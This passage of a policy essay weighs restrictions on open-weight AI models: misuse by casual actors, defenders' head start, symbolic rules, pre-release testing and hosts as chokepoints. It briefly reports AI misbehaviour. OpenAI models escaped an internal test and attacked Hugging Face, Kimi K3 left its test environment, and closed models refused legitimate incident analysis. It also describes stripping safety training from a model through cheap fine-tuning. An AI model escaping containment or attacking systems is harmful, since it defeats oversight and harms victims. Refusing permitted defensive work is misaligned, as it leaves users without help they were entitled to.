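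A more serious objection is that governments could wait for the first real harm and act then. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which governments will panic and ban them. He thinks fighting for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail. Waiting is defensible for hacking, since most victims recover and companies can fix the flaws. But a ban passed after an attack would not recall the model the attackers used.

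Waiting for signs of harm before restricting release is riskier with biological weapons. Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective long before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should give warning of a large one. But he concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

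How much this matters depends on how capable people expect models to become. *AI #179 Part 2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a comment by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies the use of AI. Mollick thinks most people who discuss open weights do not expect AI to pose grave biological risks. If they are right, releasing a model's weights by mistake would do fairly little harm, even though the release could not be undone.

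### Small obstacles stop many people

Obstacles that each stop a minority of casual actors can together stop most of them. Suppose these actors have to find a copy of a restricted model, find a machine that can run it and get the software working, and each step stops 30% of those who reach it. Only 34% get through all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If each step stops just 2% of determined actors, 94% of them get through.

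These invented figures probably overstate the effect, because people who get past the first step are less likely than average to give up at the next. A volunteer can also remove a step for everyone by republishing the model with simple instructions, which raises the share of casual actors who succeed from 34% to 49% or more.

Özcan and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are copies that someone has deliberately stripped of safety training. Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests.

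MacCarthy proposes targeting the places where people find and run the models. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of them. His argument is wrong for small models but more plausible for one as large as Kimi K3, though foreign hosts would still be available.

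He also compares the ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison answers the claim that an imperfect ban is pointless, but it doesn't show that this ban would work. Guns, unlike model weights, are physical objects, and pirated films are still easy to find despite copyright law.

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz argues that attackers have historically been short of talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals. A capable model can replace much of that talent, so the scale of an attack depends more on money. If so, limiting access to the model matters more than it did when attackers also needed a team of experts.

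Even weak obstacles could matter a lot where the possible harm is very large. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a terrorist could train the knowledge back in. On his figures, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. Both of his estimates are very uncertain, and the reduction in risk comes from changing the model before release, not from withholding it.

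Greenblatt thinks limiting the release of models at this level would save many lives, but he advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign for it. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce it by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He would oppose releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive on their own.

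### A model that companies can't use

Mollick argued in June 2026 that barring companies from hosting or using a model would shrink its market and tool support, even if individuals could still download it. If hosts drop a very large model, casual users lose the cheap way to run it, software developers have less reason to make it easy to install, and its maker earns less to spend on the next model. MacCarthy similarly expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as other dark-web services.

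Lambert opposes a ban but agrees it would do great commercial damage. He warns that barring Chinese open-weight models from the United States would "demolish the open model economy" growing there, including hosts and companies that fine-tune models for customers.

It is much less clear that misuse would fall along with the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that barring American businesses from open models would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". On this point he is arguing against his company's commercial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from such a ban.

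The indirect effects are probably modest if the rule covers only a few models. Programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM run many different open-weight models, so people will keep improving these programs as long as any popular open model stays legal, and criminals can use them to run a banned one. Developers may not lose much income either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. The argument for indirect effects is stronger when a model is so large that few people can run it without a host, or when its developer depends on American customers.

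Restrictions on closed models can also increase demand for open ones. After the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, many more American companies began talking about open models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026). The most capable open models were Chinese, which left the companies with a dilemma.

### More time for defenders

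New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, so defenders can use them before attackers can run them in private. Mowshowitz argues that defenders need this head start. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing the flaws it finds.

The head start has been getting shorter. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the capability lag for leading open-weight models was 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. (CFG's *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months by the research group Epoch AI, but it covered other tasks.) Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos within a year, but Zhipu's newest model apparently came close in five months.

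Call the lag L, measured from the day defenders first get the capability, and suppose a rule adds d months. Defenders then have L + d months to prepare instead of L. The benefit is:

*Harm avoided between month L and month L + d, plus any later harm that the extra preparation prevents*

The second part is easy to overestimate. It is positive only if the delay changes what defenders do, for example by letting them fix flaws instead of cleaning up after attacks. If they would have fixed the same flaws on the same dates without the rule, the harm after month L + d is unchanged and the second part is zero.

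To illustrate with invented harm figures, suppose an open-weight model would cause 100 units of harm a month if nobody had prepared for it. Once the closed model appears, defenders remove a fixed share of the original exposure each month. The rule gives them three more months to do this before the open release.

| Exposure removed each month | Lag | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Harm avoided |
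|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 180 | 45 | 135 (75%) |
| 10% | 7 months | 45 | 0 | 45 (100%) |
| 2% | 4 months | 2,116 | 1,849 | 267 (13%) |
| 2% | 7 months | 1,849 | 1,600 | 249 (13%) |

In the first row, 60% of the exposure remains when the weights come out at month 4, and it falls steadily to zero at month 10. Harm starts at 60 units a month and averages 30 over those six months, for a total of 180. The rule delays release by three months, so harm starts at 30 units a month and averages 15 over the remaining three months, for a total of 45. The 135 units avoided are all harm that would have occurred during the delay.

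Suppose the rule comes with an early-access programme, and defenders remove 15% a month during the delay before returning to 10%. In the four-month case, exposure at month 7 is 15% instead of 30%, and the harm after that is about 11 units instead of 45. The total benefit rises to 169 units, of which 135 come from the delay and 34 from the extra preparation.

In the example, harm occurs at a steady rate, as with fraud. Some harm instead comes from attackers breaking into each unpatched system once. If nobody patches anything during a delay, the delay only postpones those break-ins. A rule could even slow preparation. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. In that case, the second part of the benefit would be negative.

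Amodei fears that a capable model could soon help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while defences against it would take years to build even in the best case. The bottom two rows of the table are closer to this situation. In those rows, the delay prevents more harm in absolute terms than it does when defenders are fast, but 87% of the harm still occurs. To protect against such a weapon, the delay would have to last for years, which in practice is close to a ban.

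### When another developer publishes an equal model

A rule that delays a model's release gives defenders the full delay only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, without comparable safety evaluations. If OpenAI had held its model back for another six months, defenders would have gained only those few weeks.

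The gaps in 2026 were also short. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. Moonshot published Kimi K3 at the end of July. If K3 is at least as good at hacking, stopping GLM-5.2 alone would have gained defenders two months at most. An American release limit could not have stopped either model, because both developers are Chinese. The Chinese government could have, but Webster infers from its inaction that officials didn't consider either release an unacceptable risk.

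One reply is to slow foreign developers down, which lengthens the lag L instead of adding d. Amodei would do this by tightening controls on chip exports to China and cracking down on distillation. He opposes a blanket ban on open weights. Lambert regards Anthropic's campaign against distillation as an attempt to get the government to protect its business. Amodei has an obvious commercial interest, but he could still be right about the effect on the lag.

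The other reply is to seek international agreement. Bengio responded to Mythos in April 2026 by calling for urgent international cooperation (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models and says it would have to include China to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy points out that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. He would also allow models, open or closed, into the American market only if they comply with American safety rules, to give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate.

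China may have its own reason to restrict release. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* notes that it is contradictory for the government to censor the internet while Chinese companies distribute models that permanently escape that censorship. So far this has not led Beijing to stop them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, wants much stricter limits. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Training Kimi K3 very probably took more than ten times the permitted number of calculations. A server with eight B300 chips, which can barely hold K3, would also exceed the hardware limit, because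 each B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The treaty would therefore rule out new models of K3's size and make it hard to run existing copies unsupervised, though people could still run small models on home computers.

MIRI aims to prevent AI takeover, and the effect on open weights is a by-product. Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals are incompatible with open weights treat this as collateral damage.

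Lambert, who opposes a ban, thinks only a global agreement could cap the capability of open models, and he says the world isn't close to one. The high cost of training would make an agreement simpler, because it would need to bind only the companies and governments that can afford to train a leading model. Lambert doubts that this group is shrinking, since he has not yet seen rising costs drive developers out. Breaches would be easy to detect because publishing weights is a public act, but people would have copied the files by then, so an agreement would have to deter each release in advance.

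## The case that restrictions miss determined actors and mainly signal

Critics of restrictions often combine three claims: that determined actors will get the models anyway, that the burden will fall on law-abiding users, and that the real purpose is political or commercial. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government can sincerely pass a law that criminals evade, and a law meant to protect American companies could still keep a dangerous model from some criminals.

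### The industry letter

On July 20, 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The options included purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Four days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face among the original 25 signatories.

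OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that their absence quickly became the focus of coverage, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic is not on the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash, as well as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, three of the five hosts whose safety documentation Balston reviewed.

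The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think many outsiders examining a model will find flaws its developer missed, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. Instead of restrictions, they want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

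The signatories' letter is almost entirely about what lawful users and defenders would lose under a ban. They never argue that criminals would get round it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputes the claim about defenders and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers.

Most of the signatories also have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies like Replit, which builds products on other developers' models, want cheaper models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because a ban would remove some of its cheapest competitors, but Forlini suggests that OpenAI may be more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

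### How determined actors get round a rule

*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (Just Security, 2025) argues that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". To comply, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. A blocked buyer could still steal the files or get them through an intermediary, as already happens with restricted chips.

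The same article accepts that the risk varies by actor. China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones. This concession matters because a control that fails against a state might still hinder a small group with little money. The article also recommends assessing each model individually and reserving the most dangerous for vetted researchers. That is a release limit, so the article objects only to controls based on who the user is.

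R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Supporters could reply that restrictions are meant to keep casual actors from using it easily.

In the most developed version of the argument, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will displace users to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall. Gomes thinks subsidised, monitored cloud services from governments would keep more people where someone can audit them, though those set on avoiding oversight would still leave.

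Whether displacement makes misuse worse depends on how much the supervision was achieving. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model through hosts, and the hosts stop 30 of them, so 70 succeed. A new rule then makes the hosts drop the model. If 20 people give up and 80 switch to an unsupervised copy, successful misuse rises from 70 to 80. If 50 give up, it falls to 50. In general:

*The rule backfires if the share who give up is smaller than the share the hosts were stopping*

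Balston's review of hosts' documentation suggests that hosts may stop very few misusers. If so, displacement can hardly make things worse, although investigators would lose customer records that might help them after a crime. The displacement argument also doesn't apply to people who already run models on their own machines, since nobody is supervising them now.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade technology restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the benefit. Gomes cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This does not show how many more chips China would have bought if the sales had been legal. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees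 were using prohibited public AI tools. An organisation counts towards the 69% even if only one employee breaks the rule. These employees were also mostly trying to get their work done, so they are a poor guide to how criminals behave.

His stronger point is that people could misuse closed models instead. In a 2024 experiment he cites, researchers removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Restricting open weights would not have prevented this. However, OpenAI could see the training examples and start screening them, which nobody can do on a criminal's own server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed models.

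Substitution also happens between countries. The day after Anthropic was forced to withdraw its two best models, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model available without borders, according to Lawfare. A competitor can thus exploit a restriction quickly, though the restriction may not have caused the release, because Z.AI must have trained the model beforehand.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that stopping American developers from publishing weights would send users around the world to Chinese models. Developers have already made more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The prediction is a persuasive objection to restricting only American developers, but it doesn't apply to a restriction that China also adopts.

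### What lawful users would lose

Open weights are most useful to people whom hosted services serve badly. Tse and colleagues mention organisations that must keep sensitive data on their premises, people without reliable internet, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. Gomes adds countries with little computing power. A 2024 study he cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available. People in other countries can either run a small open model on an ordinary server or send their data abroad.

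American start-ups use open models too. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, cites a July 22 letter from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter calls a ban on models available abroad "a tax on intelligence". In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices for buyers.

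The Y Combinator figure probably exaggerates the cost of banning only Chinese models, since it covers open-weight models from every country. It also counts users rather than measuring what they would lose, which is the difference between the restricted model and the best legal alternative. For example, a start-up that saves $5,000 a month by using a Chinese model instead of a closed one would lose the whole $5,000 if it had to return to the closed model, but only $500 if an American open model did the job for $500 a month more than the Chinese one. DoorDash's evidence to the House committees suggests that some companies would lose little.

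A ban on a model can be costly for businesses and still do little to stop criminals, because a criminal can keep using the banned model while a business has to find a legal one. The better the legal alternatives are, the weaker the argument from cost becomes.

Many defenders also need affordable tools. Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model can't protect billions of devices. Local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing messages, review logs and check individual machines on that scale. These tasks mostly call for small models, so restricting only the largest ones would leave most of this benefit intact.

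### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its own systems. The attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system that took many thousands of actions.

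Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They started with two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in Fortune (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers, and did in hours what would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company.

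According to Stout, the attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from an internal security test. Restricting open weights would therefore not have prevented this attack, and it could have slowed the response. GLM-5.2 had been out for only about a month, so a rule delaying its release by three months would have kept it from this defender when it was needed. The usual argument for giving defenders more time does not account for this drawback.

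The case is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would handle attack code, and a closed developer could offer one to security teams it had vetted. Exempting such teams from a limit on distribution would have had the same effect. But vetting takes time during an emergency, and a small company might not qualify. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run before an incident, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

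The lack of guardrails that helped this defender also helps attackers. In joint British and American government tests, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### Political and commercial motives

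Techdirt, a technology news site, makes the strongest accusation about motive. *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored* describes the campaign against TikTok as "lazy, corrupt protectionism" that took a successful company from its Chinese owner under the pretext of national security. It predicts the same treatment for Chinese AI, followed by attempts to outlaw open models more generally, so that Americans have to pay for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

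With the TikTok law, the US government treated a threat as urgent and then hesitated. As the January 2025 deadline for a sale passed, Donald Trump, then president-elect, signalled that he was ready to delay the ban, according to Opinio Juris' *The US-China Mirror* (2025). But the law eventually forced a sale, so it was more than symbolic. It also targeted a single company that had to keep operating the service, and open weights have no such target.

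Stout similarly expects restrictions on Chinese models to work "chiefly as industrial protection", because of limits on the legal tools available. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block foreign transactions but exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A ban on a free file would face the same problem. The measures most likely to survive in court therefore target services and transactions, which matter much more to businesses than to someone who downloads a file in private.

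That is a prediction of a bad effect, which wouldn't prove a hidden motive. Officials' public statements are better evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July over the alleged theft of American intellectual property through distillation. MacCarthy describes the threatened restrictions as retaliation for distillation, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to list Chinese companies to protect investment in American models. Forlini reports that officials considering a ban also wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack.

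Techdirt's prediction has not come true so far. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by October the government had put no further Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. No general ban has followed either.

### Signs of a symbolic rule

A symbolic rule expresses disapproval or resolve but does little to change the behaviour it targets. Sociologists of law have studied such rules since at least the 1960s, when Vilhelm Aubert wrote about Norway's 1948 law on the working conditions of housemaids. The law limited the maids' hours but relied largely on their complaints for enforcement, and many households ignored it.

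A rule can have weak results without being symbolic. The legal sociologist John Griffiths observes that careful studies generally find rules have few of their intended effects, and that it is often unclear whether the rule caused the effects that do appear. Some gap between a law and what people do is normal. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, gives the example of drivers going 74 miles per hour where the limit is 65. Without the limit, they might go 90.

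Political scientists have studied why governments adopt measures that they have little reason to expect will work. Allan McConnell calls these placebo policies and gives the British government's appointment of a "Drugs Tsar" in 1998 as an example. He argues that visibly doing something is often the least risky way out of a policy trap. *Squaring the Circle* (Bandau, 2021) summarises this trap as a combination of a complex problem, high expectations of action and little capacity to act. The American government was in much the same position after the launch of Kimi K3, because it was under pressure to respond to a model file that it couldn't recall.

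This research suggests five signs that a rule is mainly symbolic:

- It exempts the thing it names.
- It provides no money or staff for enforcement.
- It sets no measure of success.
- It follows a political event and not an incident of harm.
- It binds only people who already comply.

The table shows how they apply to the January 2025 export control on model weights, which exempted published weights, and to the DHS order against DeepSeek. Both are assessed as measures against misuse, although preventing misuse was not the main purpose of either.

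| Sign | Export control with its published-weights exemption | DHS order on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts what it names | Yes for open weights, no for closed ones | No, though agencies can request exceptions |
| No means of enforcement | No; the Commerce Department already runs a licensing system | No; agencies control their own machines and CISA decides on exceptions |
| No measure of success | Yes; it set limits on exports, not a target for less harm | Yes; agencies can count removals, but not misuse prevented |
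| Follows a political event | Unclear; it came in the Biden administration's last days, after years of chip controls | Unclear; it came eight days after Kimi K3's launch, but concerned another developer |
| Binds only those already complying | Partly; closed developers already guarded their weights, but would have needed licences to send them to many countries | Partly; it binds any agency still using DeepSeek |

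The department meant the export control to keep the best closed models from rival states, so it made sense to exempt open weights that anyone could already download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post with almost the same title as Gomes's paper, compares the exemption to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. If the control had been meant to stop misuse of open models, the exemption would have defeated its purpose.

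Government-device bans do nothing about misuse by outsiders, but they are more than symbolic if the aim is to protect government data. The DHS order was a poor signal because the government didn't publish it for almost three months. The state bans look more like signals, since several governors acted within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

A ban can also be too narrow to achieve its purpose. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The DHS order covers only DeepSeek, so it wouldn't have required the agency to remove the Alibaba model.

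Some of these signs are more informative than others. Exempting the thing a rule names, or binding only people who already comply, directly limits what the rule can achieve. Timing is much weaker evidence, because a rule meant to prevent a first disaster has to come before any incident. A missing budget matters little when compliance is easy to check. Even all five signs together don't prove motive, because an honest but careless legislature could write a rule that has them all.

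### When a signal changes behaviour

A rule may be both symbolic and effective. The legal theorist Van Klink, drawing on earlier work by Georg Jellinek, treats law as both a practical instrument and an expression of how a society sees itself. Public disapproval can also change what people do even when few people are fined. Geisinger, in *Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects*, argues that this can work in large groups, although legal scholars have tended to think it works only in small, close-knit communities.

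The Trump administration has considered a policy that would depend almost entirely on this effect. In November 2026 three people told Reuters about a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters described it as a "name and shame" approach that would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, responded that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used Chinese ones only through approved American providers. The company evidently thought it needed to defend its choice, though its statement doesn't show that it had reduced its use of Chinese models.

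Official disapproval does not yet appear to have made Chinese models unpopular. In October, three months after threats of a ban, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, though, and their use might have grown faster without the threats.

Even a successful campaign of this kind would do little to reduce misuse, because companies that fear bad publicity are unlikely to be the ones committing fraud. Signals matter more when they reach developers and hosts. A developer that expects a government to react badly may test its next model for longer or remove dangerous material from the training data, and a host may start filtering requests. Criminals ignore the signal, but these changes still affect what they can get.

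Enforceable rules can also work if they apply early enough. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work at the right points in the chain, though not on weights that are already public. MacCarthy also opposes a ban, but says the industry campaign "overshot its mark" because it doesn't follow that open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

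Schnapper-Casteras wants regulators and prosecutors to "focus on conduct, not code", for example by prosecuting fraud and trade secret theft. This avoids burdening lawful users, and it works reasonably well when police can identify the offender and victims can recover. It offers much less protection against an anonymous criminal in a country that won't extradite, or against a biological attack, because punishment would come after people had died.

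## The case for testing models and regulating hosts instead of banning weights

Some people would require tests of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its developer releases it, rather than ban open weights or exempt them from regulation. Some would also place duties on hosts, the companies that run models for others. How much this approach differs from a ban depends on what happens to models that fail the tests. Its effect on misuse depends largely on how many misusers need a host.

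### The same tests for open and closed models

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this proposal in July 2026, after people accused his company, Anthropic, of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants testers to check before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and whether it has alignment problems, meaning a tendency to act against its developer's intentions. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing should settle whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce that risk.

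Similar ideas had support in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of leading models that same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. The plan closely resembled one from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head.

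According to MacCarthy, the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. He finds this absurd and sees no reason to exempt the successor to Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 just because Meta plans to publish the weights. Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

Testing open models for accidents is worthwhile even though anyone can remove their guardrails afterwards. Most users never do, and a test can find faults that would hurt them, such as an agent that attacks websites unprompted. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that such testing is pointless. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can also remove the guardrails of closed models, though their developers can at least screen for it. To assess deliberate misuse, testers have to measure what a model can do without its guardrails.

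### When a test amounts to a ban

Critics think Amodei's proposals would amount to a ban. Masnick wrote in a Techdirt headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), the software developer Xe Iaso likewise argues that anyone who advocates a de facto ban is advocating a ban. Both were responding to the proposals as a whole. Limits on chips and distillation would weaken the best Chinese open models, and a test could then block the strongest of those that remained.

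Whether the test alone would amount to a ban depends on how testers treat safeguards. One simple way to set a pass mark is to limit the following quantity:

*Risk = harm the model could help people do × share of misuse that its safeguards miss*

As an invented example, suppose a test allows 20 units of harm after safeguards, and the filters and monitoring around a closed model miss 10% of misuse. A closed model capable of 200 units of harm would pass. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so they miss nearly everything, and the model would fail if it were capable of more than 20 units. The same test would therefore let closed models have ten times the raw capability for harm.

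Amodei is therefore right that he isn't proposing to ban open models as a category, since most of them would pass easily. But the proposal would in effect ban the leading ones, as his critics say. If closed models keep improving and the limit stays where it is, open models would fall further behind them each year. Testers could avoid this by leaving the guardrails on during the test, but then the test would be a poor measure of misuse.

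More capable open models could pass testing if developers learn to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights they publish, leaving nothing for misusers to unlock. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a promising method. More capable models might also pass if defences improve, because the same capability would then do less harm.

Amodei does not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails testing. MacCarthy thinks a review is ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail it. Under his approach, testing would replace a ban on a whole category with bans on individual models. Requiring models to pass before publication would also raise the problem of prior restraint.

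David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, mocks Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. The cost of testing is probably a minor part of that problem, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford tests. Delay and official discretion are more serious. A regulator that takes six months to review each open model would use up all of the current capability lag.

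### Tiers between open and closed

Testing could also decide how widely a developer may share a model, instead of only whether it may publish the weights. CFG, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes matching openness to demonstrated safety. Its proposal amounts to four levels of access:

| Level of access | Which models | Who gets what | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
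| Open release | Most models | Anyone can download the weights | No |
| Verified download | Leading models above a risk threshold but with clear scientific benefits | Credentialed researchers can download the weights | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Sandbox | Models that researchers need to study without holding the weights | Users work with the model on a controlled system | Yes |
| No release | Models that nobody can release safely | Outsiders get nothing | Not needed |

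CFG sets no numerical thresholds but wants government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. A developer could then support a release with a safety case, a document that makes precise claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. The scheme won't settle any dispute over a release until somebody sets the thresholds.

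Two models from 2025 show the need for common thresholds. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared standard for comparing the two models' risks.

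Verified download is the least stable level. CFG bases it on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. If 200 laboratories hold a model's weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 87%. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. A sandbox avoids this risk because the weights never leave the controlled system, but researchers have less freedom to change the model.

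### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage that most users must pass through and a few companies control. Khawam, who thinks export controls can work at chokepoints, begins with the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026. The directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers.

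An article in Just Security argues that the debate over export controls has focused on chips and weights and neglected the option of controlling the answers a model gives to foreign users. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks American policy concentrates too much on denying chips to rivals and should focus more on cloud services, identity systems, monitoring tools and the interfaces through which other programs use a model.

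Product builders are another possible chokepoint. Buytaert notes in *Responsibility follows control* that the company that builds a model into a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system logs. These decisions can stop a customer-service bot from emptying a bank account, but they don't protect against a criminal who builds his own product.

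Hosts are a weaker chokepoint than chip makers because very few companies can make advanced chips, while anyone with rented servers and some engineering skill can become a host. Hosts are attractive to regulators because they can see so much.

### What a host can see and do

Most users of the largest open-weight models rely on hosts because the hardware is expensive. Those who rent a server instead still depend on a cloud company, but it knows much less than a host does about what they are doing.

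| Company | Knows who is paying? | Sees prompts and answers? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Usually | Yes, while processing them | A single request or a whole account |
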